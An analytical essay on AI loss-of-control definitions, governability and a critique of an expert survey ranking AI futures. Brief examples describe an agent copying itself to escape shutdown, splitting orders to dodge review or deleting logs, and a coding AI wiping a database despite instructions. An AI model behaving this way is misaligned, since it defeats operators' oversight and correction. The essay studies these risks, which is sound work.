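# Differential risk from high-level AI: how controllable and governable different AI futures are

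## What does it mean to control an AI system, and to lose control of one?

High-level AI is AI that can do most of the cognitive tasks a person can do. It could arrive in many forms. One government might keep it under guard, a dozen companies might sell rival versions, or anyone with enough computing power might run a copy at home. Some of these futures look more dangerous than others, and some would leave people more say over what the AI does. Differential risk is how much the likelihood and severity of harm differ between AI systems or futures.

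California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the safety incidents that developers of advanced AI must identify and report, and the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI lists it as a risk that they must assess and mitigate. But the phrase has no settled meaning. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares existing definitions and finds that they differ on how capable the AI has to be and whether people could ever regain control.

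### Risk and its four sources

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Suppose one AI future has a one-in-ten chance of a $1 billion accident, and another has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a $1 trillion accident. The expected loss is $100 million in both, but a government would prepare for them differently. A comparison of futures therefore has to report likelihood and severity separately. Because there is no historical record from which to calculate either, analysts use scenarios, which are consistent descriptions of possible futures meant for planning, not forecasting.

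Many scenarios depend on agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by acting on their environment. A program that finds a supplier, negotiates a price and pays is an agent in this sense, but one that only drafts a letter to the supplier is not. An agent's autonomy is how much it does without a person's approval, and its generality is the range of tasks it can do competently.

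Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, separated three sources of harm. Misuse is deliberate, as when a fraudster uses synthetic audio in a phishing attack. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. Structural risk arises when AI changes the circumstances in which people decide, so that competent and well-meaning people come under pressure to do something dangerous. Their main example is nuclear deterrence. Better data processing might let one state track a rival's missiles and submarines that used to be safe from a first strike. The rival would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) adds harmful feedback loops between AI and society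 to the structural class.

Agential risk, the fourth class, is harm from a system's own pursuit of goals. For example, an agent with a long task to finish might read in the company's e-mail that its operators will switch it off tonight, and copy itself to an outside server so that the task can continue. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme would count this as an accident, since nobody intended it. A good reason to class it separately is that the system, unlike a car with a faulty sensor, can work against the people trying to fix it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, argue that systems that actively resist correction are much harder to recover from than those that are merely unpredictable.

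Some cases fit more than one class. When an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive. The software was also at fault. Federal investigators found that it detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to classify her accurately as a pedestrian or predict her path. The death was therefore both an accident and a structural harm, and any count of incidents by class depends on how far back the analyst traces the causes.

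### Two accounts of control

In most writing on AI safety, control means people's ability to set goals for a system, see what it does, correct it and stop it. Loss of control then means that people can no longer reliably predict, steer or stop the system, or the processes they have handed over to it.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) distinguishes types of control by how much judgement each leaves to the machine. Its example is a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!"

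- Under **explicit** control the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
- Under **implicit** control it obeys with some common sense and pulls over at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- Under **aligned** control it works out that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom, and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under **delegated** control it waits for no command. It stops at a gym, because it has concluded that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

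Literal obedience is dangerous, and the passenger taken to the gym is no longer in charge of anything, even if the trip is good for their health. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both safety and control, as part of a wider argument that people cannot fully control advanced AI. The scale is useful even to readers who don't accept that argument. Uuk and colleagues, for instance, place loss of control in the middle of the scale. In their account, developers lose control when implicit or aligned control fails and they can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does.

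The scale describes only one person giving one order to one machine, so it is of little use to a company whose AI obeys every order while the business slides into trouble. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the people instead, defining control as their ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are "not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, and nobody who plays fair controls whether they win the lottery, because they cannot win reliably.

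Chin and colleagues distinguish the *entity*, which sets goals, from the *system*, which the entity uses to achieve them. A person, a company or a state can be an entity, and an entity can be part of its own system, as a teacher is part of how a class learns. They define a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably achieve it. An entity is in control of *g* if it has some system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes. A company can therefore be in control of one goal and not of another, even when the second is a step towards the first.

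On this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough. The definition is also very broad. "Plausible" and "reliable" depend on context, and a heater too weak for a blizzard counts as a loss of control of the room's temperature. Chin and colleagues accept this, and say that such losses have existed for a long time. The definition is therefore a poor warning of anything peculiar to AI, but it is much better for finding out what has gone wrong, because it has four requirements that an investigator can check.

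### A purchasing agent and the four requirements

A company that makes bicycles might hand its purchasing to an AI agent. The agent reads stock levels, compares suppliers' offers, places orders and pays for them. The company is the entity. Its system consists of the agent, the stock database, the bank account and a purchasing manager who oversees the rest.

**Setting and changing goals.** The company has to decide what it wants the agent to buy, and revise that decision as circumstances change. A deadlocked board can't set any goals. Overconfident managers may set goals the agent can't meet, such as halving the cost of parts, because they think the software is more capable than it is. The most common problem may be that the company can't change the goals it has already set. For example, it may decide to drop a supplier with a bad labour record, then find that its contracts and software depend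 on the agent's current instructions and that changing them would cost more than management will pay.

The system must have a working loop in which it repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides what to do and intervenes. There are two such loops here, one through which the agent deals with the suppliers and one through which the company deals with the agent.

Either can fail at any step. The database records the brake pads that arrived last month but not that the workshop has since thrown some away, so the agent senses the wrong stock. Decisions can be driven by their own effects. Chin and colleagues cite two booksellers on Amazon whose pricing programs reacted to each other until one book cost more than $23 million, and a purchasing agent bidding against another company's agent could drive up prices in the same way. Interventions can come too late, as when the manager notices a strange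 payment and withdraws the agent's authority to spend, but the bank takes a day to apply the change.

Under the principle of **requisite variety**, which the cybernetician Ross Ashby formulated in 1956, a controller needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances it must counter. Suppose a port closes. The agent could buy from forty suppliers, but the company has approved only three, and all three ship through that port. Chin and colleagues would say that the agent has enough *intrinsic* variety (what it can do) but too little *effective* variety (what it will do), which is the kind that must match the disturbances.

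The manager also has a variety problem. She can carefully check thirty orders a day. When the agent places three thousand, she can still judge any one of them, but not all of them. Courts that receive large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence have the same problem.

**Sufficient alignment among the parts.** In this account, two goals are aligned if actions taken for one help achieve the other, and misaligned if those actions jeopardize the other. If the company rates its purchasing agent on price per part, the agent can score very well by buying the cheapest brake pads available, even if they wear out in a month. The bank Wells Fargo had a similar problem with human staff, who opened fake accounts when it rewarded them for the number of accounts each customer opened. Parts on the same level can also conflict. If the purchasing agent promises suppliers quick payment in return for a discount,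 but a finance agent delays every payment to conserve cash, the company loses the discount even though both agents are pursuing goals that serve it.

The last two requirements are in tension. Permission to buy from any supplier would let the agent work around the closed port, but also give it many more ways to buy the wrong thing. Spending caps and approved lists reduce that risk but leave the agent fewer ways around the closure. A company usually cannot maximize both, so it has to keep adjusting the balance as it learns how the agent behaves.

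A failure can involve more than one requirement. The bad brake pads are a case of misalignment, but an inspector could equally blame the sensing, since nobody measured wear. Chin and colleagues make the same point about the space shuttle Challenger. Its rubber seal could not cope with the cold, which is a lack of variety and leads to designing a better seal. But NASA launched on such a cold morning because its goal of launching often had come into conflict with its goal of launching safely, and that explanation leads to changing the launch schedule.

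The level at which the failure occurs also matters. When one delivery goes wrong, the company loses control of that delivery but keeps making bicycles. The Titanic could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but it sank because the iceberg ruptured five. Chin and colleagues therefore hold that a claim about lost control is incomplete without details of who lost it and at what level.

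### How control is lost, and how badly

The International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts, distinguishes passive from active loss of control. In the passive case, people hand over decisions because they trust the system or because their competitors have handed over theirs, and the decisions grow too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The bicycle company would lose control this way if it dismissed its buyers and, after a few years, nobody on the staff knew the suppliers and the manager approved each day's list unread. In the active case, the system behaves in ways that evade or oppose oversight. The agent might split a large order into small ones to stay under the sum that triggers a review, or delete entries from its log.

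Official definitions of loss of control differ. The European code describes it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues apply both definitions to a real incident, in which a coding AI wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This can count as loss of control under the European definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but not under the report's, because regaining control was simple. Whether loss of control has already happened therefore depends partly on the definition used.

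Stix and colleagues propose to treat it as a matter of degree, along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded** loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
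- **Strict** loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

(Uuk and colleagues summarise the bounded degree as one of low persistence. That makes it sound milder than the original description, in which containment is possible but hard.)

To find the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and extracted 40 scenarios of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage, among them four of extinction, two of engineered pandemics and two of attacks on vital infrastructure. The line between deviation and bounded loss comes from a 2011 risk assessment by the US government, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, or about $1.4 billion after inflation. They then converted dollars to a scale from 0 to 100:

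position = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale is $550 trillion, which represents extinction. The $1.4 billion threshold falls at 62 on the scale, and the least costly of the twelve scenarios, at $30 billion, falls at about 71.

This arithmetic puts all twelve scenarios above the threshold, so none of them illustrates deviation, the degree that would include something like the deleted database. Stix and colleagues also used the same dollar figure for both axes, because persistence is so hard to price. Severity and persistence therefore rise together on their chart, which cannot show a harm that is small but impossible to stop, or one that is huge but soon over. The three degrees are helpful as vocabulary, but they measure only one dimension, and Stix and colleagues themselves call the boundaries inexact.

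### Control is not alignment

An AI system as a whole is aligned to the extent that it pursues what its developers or users intend. Alignment is easy to confuse with control. Uuk and colleagues hold that perfect alignment with the developer is enough to keep a system controllable but is not necessary, since safety measures may keep an unaligned system under control. For example, the purchasing agent that cares only about price stays under control, despite its bad goal, if it has a spending cap and a manager who reads its orders and can revoke its payment key at once. How long such measures would suffice as systems grow more capable is disputed.

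Alignment secures control only if the intentions the system serves include people's intention to go on correcting it. Yampolskiy's gym-bound car may act only for its passenger's good, but the passenger still has no say. Control also depends on whose intentions the system serves. A system that faithfully follows its developer may refuse a user's instruction, and the more reliably it does so, the less control the user has.

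Chin and colleagues seem to disagree, since they make alignment a requirement of control, but the disagreement is mostly about what "alignment" means. They judge alignment by the effects of actions at the points where two goals meet, and they expect an entity to produce it through constraints and incentives. A purchasing agent focused only on price would pass their test if constraints made its purchases serve the company, whatever goal its training gave it.

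### A controlled system in an ungovernable future

Governability is how far institutions can observe, steer and halt the development and use of AI in a given future. Control of individual systems does not guarantee governability, because society may be unable to stop all AI systems even if every operator can stop their own.

Suppose every bicycle maker has an AI purchasing agent that works perfectly, and each company can read its agent's logs, change its goals and shut it down. The agents save money, so a company that keeps its human buyers loses sales to companies that use agents. The same happens in accounting, then design, then management. As wages shrink, businesses have less reason to serve people who live on wages, and a state that draws its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to them. Any company could still shut down its agent, but it would lose orders to a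 rival, and these trends would continue.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that a gradual loss of control could end in an existential catastrophe. Incremental progress in AI would erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state, as incentives drew each of them away from what people want. Their argument does not depend on hostile AI or a sudden jump in capability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents and no single defining event. In its pathway, AI displaces people from jobs until they cannot afford basic needs. An operator's off switch would not help in such a case, and much of the remedy would lie in how societies adapt to AI and provide for people.

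Every company here meets all four of Chin and colleagues' requirements, but humanity as a whole fails the first because it has no way to set a goal for what the companies do collectively. Chin and colleagues compare ordinary control to a shepherd who moves a flock without directing each sheep. In gradual disempowerment, every sheep is directed but nobody steers the flock. Conversely, a society with strong institutions could survive many deviations by individual systems and still decide where AI as a whole should go.

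Kulveit and colleagues use an argument from incentives to assess how likely the slide is, and they call for more research and data collection. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt, because people who are losing their incomes can still vote during part of the slide, and they can strike or riot. A collapse in consumer demand would also hurt the companies that pay for the next generation of AI. Any of these might halt the slide, or only make it more violent.

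The measurements described above cannot settle this question. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because it is too uncertain for their method, which needs an outcome that someone can price. Uuk and colleagues exclude passive and delegated loss of control from their review of the evidence.

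## How has risk been compared across whole AI futures?

Researchers can ask experts how bad and how likely they think a harm is, even when it has no price and no precedent. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) did this for whole AI futures in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*. They asked about 14 factors, from the speed of technical progress to the strength of international agreements, and combined the answers into four scenarios. All three worked at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers. They posted their first version in early November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and published the article in the journal *Futures* in August 2023.

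The ratings of individual features suggest that experts saw more danger in how countries and companies behave than in how capable AI becomes. The comparison of whole futures is much weaker evidence, because Kilian and colleagues never asked anyone to judge a whole future, or even two features together.

### Ruling out futures that contradict themselves

The study adapts **general morphological analysis**, a method that the astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed at the California Institute of Technology for problems that are hard to measure. An analyst lists the factors that matter and a few possible states, called conditions, for each. A configuration combines one condition from every factor. Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, uses the example of objects that vary in colour, texture and size. Five colours, five textures and three sizes make 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 configurations,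 one of which is a red, rough, large object.

Every new factor multiplies the number of configurations, and there are soon too many to examine individually. Analysts therefore take conditions two at a time and ask whether they could coexist. Swedish defence researchers did this when they studied the future of the country's bomb shelters after the Cold War. Giving everybody the same quality of shelter contradicted giving priority to the largest cities, so the researchers could discard every configuration that contained both. Ritchey estimates that a problem with 100,000 configurations needs only a few hundred such judgements.

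*Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives three reasons to reject a pair of conditions: they contradict each other by definition, experience shows that they do not occur together, or people find the combination unacceptable. Analysts should settle what is possible before they argue about what is desirable. Usually 1 to 10 percent of configurations remain, but models of the distant future often keep many more because little can be excluded with confidence.

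None of this requires a number for how likely or harmful anything is. A later overview, *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2022), still describes the method as "non-quantified". The method identifies which futures are internally consistent. Kilian and colleagues also wanted to know which of those futures were likely and which were dangerous, so they replaced the usual small working group with a survey and added scores.

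### Fourteen factors and 46 conditions

Six of the factors in the study concern the technology:

- Capability runs from AI that barely improves on the systems of 2022 to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means a system that matches people in every field and can improve itself. Between them are moderate progress and an AI ecology, in which many interacting systems jointly reach human or superhuman ability.
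- Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A slow one lasts decades. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days. Two moderate versions take months or years, and differ in whether the change catches society by surprise or governments and companies deliberately pursue it.
- Diffusion is how widely advanced AI is held. It can be centralised in one laboratory or government programme, multipolar among leading companies in several countries, or decentralised, so that anyone can use it.
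- The remaining three are the timeline, the kind of AI that gets there (today's methods, new ones or a hybrid) and whatever accelerates progress, such as a new algorithm that suddenly makes much better use of existing computers.

Another group covers the social setting. It includes the dominant class of risk, the most serious technical safety problem, and race dynamics, which range from international cooperation to an arms race. The last group, which Kilian and colleagues label "control", consists of safety techniques, corporate governance, international governance, the type of organisation that first builds advanced AI, and the region where it does so. The label is loose, because the location of a developer's headquarters may affect how well people can direct and stop its systems but is hardly a form of control.

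The paper gives the number of conditions as 47, but its ratings table and appendix both contain 46. Four factors have four conditions each and ten have three, for a total of 16 + 30 = 46. These also produce 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 configurations, the total that Kilian and colleagues report. The miscount does not affect any rating.

### Who answered, and what they rated

Survey respondents rated how likely each condition was and what impact it would have on society and security if it happened. Kilian and colleagues took the likelihood scale from a risk-management toolkit by MITRE, an American research organisation, and devised the impact scale themselves. The results give both ratings as scores between 0 and 1. A high impact score evidently means harm and not just importance, since international cooperation on AI scored only 0.13 even though it would change a great deal.

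The researchers approached universities, AI companies (including OpenAI and DeepMind), organisations that study existential risk, machine-learning researchers, and analysts in defence and intelligence. They also recruited through online AI alignment forums and at existential risk conferences. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood but only 42 on impact, which many respondents found harder to judge. By comparison, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts.

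Respondents rated their expertise in AI safety and in governance separately, as basic, intermediate or expert. Scores from those with basic knowledge varied widely, while scores from the other two groups stayed closer to the average. Kilian and colleagues attribute this to experience. That seems plausible, but people who read the same forums and know each other's work may also agree because they share assumptions. Recruiting on alignment forums probably also attracted people who were already worried about AI.

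Fast takeoff had the highest impact score, 0.88, with a likelihood of 0.45. An arms race scored 0.86 for impact and 0.67 for likelihood. Influence-seeking, in which AI systems acquire resources and power as a means to other goals, scored 0.84 and 0.65. The arms race is the more troubling result for a government, because respondents considered it both the most harmful and the most likely of the four race conditions. Among the possible first developers, they likewise rated a private company or research institution both most harmful and most likely, at 0.77 for impact and 0.70 for likelihood. A coalition of states scored 0.15 and 0.38.

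Centralised diffusion scored 0.75 for impact but only 0.38 for likelihood. Together with fast takeoff, it makes up Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom's classic story of AI catastrophe, in which a single system leaps ahead of everyone. Kilian and colleagues take the low likelihoods as a sign that researchers were finding flaws in that story. Respondents rated slow takeoff even less likely, at 0.33, so their doubts about the classic story don't imply that they expected a gentle transition. They gave both moderate versions a likelihood of 0.55.

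The AI ecology's impact score is the most puzzling. Respondents thought this future likely (0.66) but gave it an impact of only 0.32, below the 0.41 for AI that hardly improves at all, even though the survey defined the ecology as reaching superhuman ability in several fields. The averages can't distinguish between several possible explanations. Respondents may have thought that many limited systems would be easier to contain than one general system. They may instead have associated stagnation with an economic slump, since the definition of low capability mentions falling investment, or have skimmed a long definition.

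### Why the likelihoods are not probabilities

Respondents rated the likelihood of high-level AI arriving within 20 years at 0.42, arriving in 20 to 40 years at 0.66, and taking more than 40 years at 0.43. These scores add up to 1.51. If they were probabilities and the three periods did not overlap, the total could not exceed 1.

The periods overlap slightly, because the survey defined the earliest as before 2040 and the middle one as between 2035 and 2070. But overlap could explain the whole excess only if respondents put a probability of at least 0.51 on the few years that belong to two periods. It is far more likely that they were grading plausibility rather than assigning probabilities. The four takeoff scores add up to 1.88, even though their definitions do not overlap in the same way.

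Dividing each score by the total would not fix this, because nobody asked respondents to split 100 percent among the options. The scores can support a claim such as "experts found 20 to 40 years more plausible than a shorter or longer wait", but not the paper's description of that result as "almost 70 percent probability".

Opinion has also moved since 2022. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power had all shifted towards earlier dates for AGI. The markets and models now centre on the 2030s. The low score for an arrival within 20 years is therefore evidence of what this group believed before ChatGPT, but a poor guide to what a similar group would say today.

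### How much each factor matters

Kilian and colleagues concentrate on the highest and lowest scores, but their table also shows how much the impact score varies within each factor. The spreads below are the highest impact score in each factor minus the lowest. A wider spread means respondents thought it mattered more which of the factor's conditions came about.

| Factor | Lowest impact | Highest impact | Spread |
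|---|---|---|---|
| Race dynamics | Cooperation, 0.13 | Arms race, 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Takeoff | Slow, 0.20 | Fast, 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Corporate governance | Shared outside standards, 0.12 | Declining coordination, 0.79 | 0.67 |
| First developer | Coalition of states, 0.15 | Company or research institution, 0.77 | 0.62 |
| International governance | Strong, 0.15 | Weak, 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Region | US and Western Europe, 0.20 | Asia-Pacific, 0.66 | 0.46 |
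| Timeline | Over 40 years, 0.34 | Under 20 years, 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Capability | AI ecology, 0.32 | AGI, 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Kind of AI | New methods, 0.34 | Today's methods, 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Safety techniques | Today's techniques scale up, 0.34 | Each system needs its own, 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Accelerant | New insight, 0.30 | Better use of existing computers, 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Diffusion | Decentralised, 0.40 | Centralised, 0.75 | 0.35 |
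| Technical safety problem | Hidden goals learned in training, 0.56 | Influence-seeking, 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Dominant risk | Structural, 0.58 | Misuse, 0.71 | 0.13 |

Four of the five widest spreads concern who builds advanced AI and on what terms. Capability ranks well below them. This suggests respondents thought the same technology could be much safer or much more dangerous depending on whether countries race and whether companies agree on standards. That supports reducing risk through governability, since institutions can change treaties and standards. The other of the five spreads concerns takeoff, and a fast takeoff would leave institutions very little time to change anything.

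The survey's wording may account for part of the pattern. It defines an arms race as including the militarisation of AI and a greater chance of conflict, while under cooperation nations treat AI as a global public good. A respondent who based their scores only on these descriptions would rate the two far apart. The definition of influence-seeking also includes a high potential to lose control. The factors might have ranked differently if Kilian and colleagues had described milder races or more extreme capabilities.

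The exact order also depends on small differences. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.25 (a guess, since the table contains only averages), the average of 42 answers would have a standard error of about 0.04. A spread of 0.73 is much too large to be noise of that size, but with different respondents, race dynamics could easily have come out below takeoff, at 0.68.

The survey's questions also covered impact on society and security rather than control, and two countries could fight a devastating war with AI systems that obeyed every order. A wide spread does not show that anyone can choose the better condition, since no country can bring about cooperation alone and a company that follows strict standards may lose business to one that doesn't. The table is best read as a record of what these respondents worried about, and it strongly suggests that they worried about institutions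 at least as much as machines.

### Combining the ratings in pairs

To get from single conditions to whole futures, Kilian and colleagues first had to remove combinations that made no sense. For example, the survey defines fast takeoff as AI going from human level to superintelligence within days, and low capability as AI making only marginal progress, so no future can contain both. Each is one of four conditions in its factor, so removing this pair would eliminate one in sixteen of the 15 million configurations, or 944,784.

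They seem to have removed almost no contradictory pairs. Their example of an inconsistent pair is a condition matched with itself. They report 1,120 pairs after the check, but 46 conditions can form only 1,035 pairs (46 × 45 ÷ 2). The extra pairs may come from three superintelligence scenarios that the appendix defines separately. Adding those would make 49 conditions, which form 1,119 pairs across different factors, one short of the reported number. The paper does not confirm this explanation, but if it is right, practically every pair passed the check, whether or not it was contradictory.

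*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a morphological study of how technology on Earth might develop, used a stricter check. Researchers scored the consistency of each pair from 0 to 3 and kept only pairs that scored 2 or 3. People made the decisions, with a language model supplying arguments.

Kilian and colleagues then gave each pair the average of its two conditions' scores. For example, AGI has a likelihood score of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff has 0.55, so the pair gets (0.51 + 0.55) ÷ 2 = 0.53.

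This cannot be the likelihood of both AGI and a competitive takeoff, because the combination cannot be likelier than AGI alone, at 0.51. If the scores were probabilities, the likelihood of both would be between 0.06 and 0.51, depending on how the two are related. If they were independent, it would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28.

The error grows as a scenario becomes more detailed. If fourteen independent conditions each have a probability of 0.6, the probability that all of them occur is less than one in a thousand, but their average probability is still 0.6. Real conditions are not independent, so the probability of a coherent future could be much higher than this. It would still fall with each uncertain detail an analyst added, whereas the average could stay the same or rise.

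Averaging the impact scores is consistent with the laws of probability, but it leaves out how the conditions in a pair affect each other, which is the information most needed to compare futures. Replacing an arms race with cooperation lowers the impact of any pair by half the difference between 0.86 and 0.13, or 0.365, whether takeoff is slow or fast. In reality, the effect might depend on speed. Cooperation might matter most when progress is fast, because a laboratory could pause without falling behind if it knew that its rivals would pause too. Or it might matter least then, because diplomats would have no time to act.

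### Looking for networks in the answers

Kilian and colleagues also calculated how strongly the ratings correlated and drew the conditions as a network, linking those with strong correlations. The dominant-risk and technical-risk factors have a correlation of 0.994, where 1 would mean that they move together perfectly. Accelerants and international governance have a correlation of −0.9.

The network of individual conditions included only links with a correlation above 0.6. Four conditions connected its two dense clusters: AI failures as the dominant risk, misaligned goals, hidden goals learned in training, and high-level AI arriving in 20 to 40 years. Another algorithm found two communities, meaning groups with many links inside them and few between them. One leaned towards fast takeoff and centralised diffusion, and the other towards slower transitions and wider distribution.

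The researchers infer from the correlated ratings that a change in one condition could influence another, and that analysts might one day monitor these links for early warnings. But the correlations describe how people rated the conditions and don't establish that one affects another. Pessimists who score every unpleasant condition highly will make the ratings correlate, even if an arms race has no effect on how quickly AI improves itself.

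The membership of the two communities supports this suspicion. Sixteen conditions in the fast, centralised community also appear in the ratings table, and all of them have an impact score of at least 0.53. In the other community, nearly every condition scores below 0.5. The first community includes weak governance, an arms race, influence-seeking and an arrival within 20 years, while the second includes strong governance, cooperation and a wait of over 40 years. The algorithm may have identified two kinds of world, or it may have separated the conditions respondents disliked from the others.

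### Sorting the pairs with k-means

To turn the pairs into scenarios, Kilian and colleagues used **k-means**, an algorithm that sorts points into *k* groups of similar points. The analyst chooses *k*. The algorithm begins with *k* provisional centres and assigns each point to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its points, reassigns the points, and repeats until nothing changes. The aim is to make this sum as small as possible:

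sum over all groups *j* of the sum over all points *x* in group *j* of ‖*x* − *μⱼ*‖²

Here *μⱼ* is the centre of group *j*, and ‖*x* − *μⱼ*‖ is the distance from point *x* to that centre. In this study the points are pairs of conditions, placed according to their scores. The paper describes the step only briefly, but if the two coordinates are impact and likelihood, four pairs are enough to show how it works.

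| Pair | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, arms race | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Fast takeoff, cooperation | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Slow takeoff, declining corporate coordination | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Slow takeoff, cooperation | 0.17 | 0.35 |

If set to produce three groups, k-means would put the two middle pairs together because their scores are almost the same. One pair describes a world where AI becomes superintelligent in days while nations cooperate, and the other a world where AI takes decades and companies gradually stop coordinating on safety. These worlds call for very different preparations, but the algorithm can't distinguish them because it has no information about what the conditions mean.

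The method also builds a ranking into the result. If we shuffled the 46 pairs of scores and assigned them to the conditions at random, so that cooperation might get the scores of fast takeoff, averaging and clustering would still produce groups with low scores and groups with high ones. We therefore learn nothing about AI from the fact that the results include a relatively safe future and a very dangerous one. The respondents determined which conditions fell at each end of the scale, but that was already visible in their ratings.

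Kilian and colleagues chose four groups, which they describe as running from the lowest score to the highest. They matched each condition to one of the groups and wrote a scenario around each group. This last step involved judgement, which probably kept out some of the odder combinations the algorithm would allow.

### The four futures

In **Balancing Act**, countries turn inward after the COVID-19 pandemic. The large AI companies lose their dominance, cyberattacks become the main danger, and AI remains limited for decades. An individual or small group finds a promising new approach, but advanced AI arrives only after about 2062, in decentralised form. Kilian and colleagues consider this the preferable future, with low to moderate impact.

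In **Accelerating Change**, a competitive transition takes place between about 2042 and 2062. Western technology companies consolidate control over whole industries and take power from states. AI is only moderately capable, but it changes faster than institutions can manage, so the main risk is structural. Safety standards and governance are still fairly good. The researchers consider this one of the more plausible futures, and most of its main conditions have likelihoods above 0.6.

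**Shadow Intelligent Networks** covers the same period, but the capability comes from a network of agents, none of which is very capable alone. It is modelled on Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, in which many specialised systems together do what others expect from a single general one. In the scenario, researchers discover that the agents can generalise by communicating with each other, and a runaway network with misaligned goals becomes the main danger. Respondents gave its conditions high likelihoods, several of them above 0.7. The description is hard to reconcile with the survey's definitions because it combines wide distribution with monopolies and multipolar diffusion.

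In **Emergence**, an arms race leads a government in East or South Asia to treat AI as a strategic asset. Companies either work with the military or are nationalised. Today's methods keep improving until, some time before 2042, a single secret programme makes a sudden leap by using existing computers more efficiently. The AI seeks power, and its developers may not detect that it has learned the wrong goals.

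Kilian and colleagues rate Emergence as the most harmful and the least likely of the four scenarios. Their data support the harm rating, since Emergence's fast takeoff, centralised diffusion and short timeline have an average impact of 0.80, compared with 0.31 for Balancing Act's slow takeoff, decentralised diffusion and long timeline.

Respondents rated the most dangerous future, Emergence, as exactly as plausible as the safest, Balancing Act, on the factors that Kilian and colleagues treat as central to the transition. The same three conditions of Emergence score 0.45, 0.38 and 0.42, and those of Balancing Act score 0.33, 0.49 and 0.43. Both sets add up to 1.25. A government that read only the summaries might dismiss Emergence as a remote possibility, but these ratings do not support that conclusion.

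### Exploration as a defence

Kilian and colleagues acknowledge many weaknesses, including the poor record of past AI predictions and biases in expert judgement, such as the tendency to rate kinds of events that happened recently as more likely. Some participants objected that the conditions overlapped or depended on each other. The researchers told them to rate each condition separately, treating the task as ranking rather than prediction, and planned to deal with the connections afterwards.

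Their main reply is that the study maps the range of plausible futures so that leaders can test their assumptions, and does not aim to predict any particular path. On this view, a scenario can be useful even if its estimated likelihood is badly wrong. For example, a defence ministry that has only planned for AI misuse by hackers might learn something from Shadow Intelligent Networks, where the network itself causes the trouble without anyone attacking.

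Planning this way has good support. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts of AGI to structure scenarios, and to prepare for those that are plausible, serious and neglected without waiting for agreement on how likely they are. Defence planners already take this approach to a possible war over Taiwan.

But an exploratory purpose justifies the stories better than the rankings, because calling one future less likely than another is a claim about likelihood, whatever the study is for. Exploration also depends on the consistency check, which morphological analysis uses to separate strange but possible futures from impossible ones. Ritchey warns against "false resolution", in which a model is more precise than the knowledge behind it, and recommends three grades for most problems of this kind: possible, possible but doubtful, and impossible. The study's scores are much more precise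 than that, with two decimal places, though they come from 42 people who found the question hard.

Sarma and colleagues also argue that forecasts would help decision-makers more if they were conditional, for example by estimating how a trajectory would change under a different policy. The survey could have included questions about how harmful a fast takeoff would be if countries were cooperating and if they were racing. Race dynamics and takeoff, the two factors with the widest spreads, have four conditions each, so sixteen such questions would have covered every combination.

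## Do other scenario studies and expert panels rank the dangers the same way?

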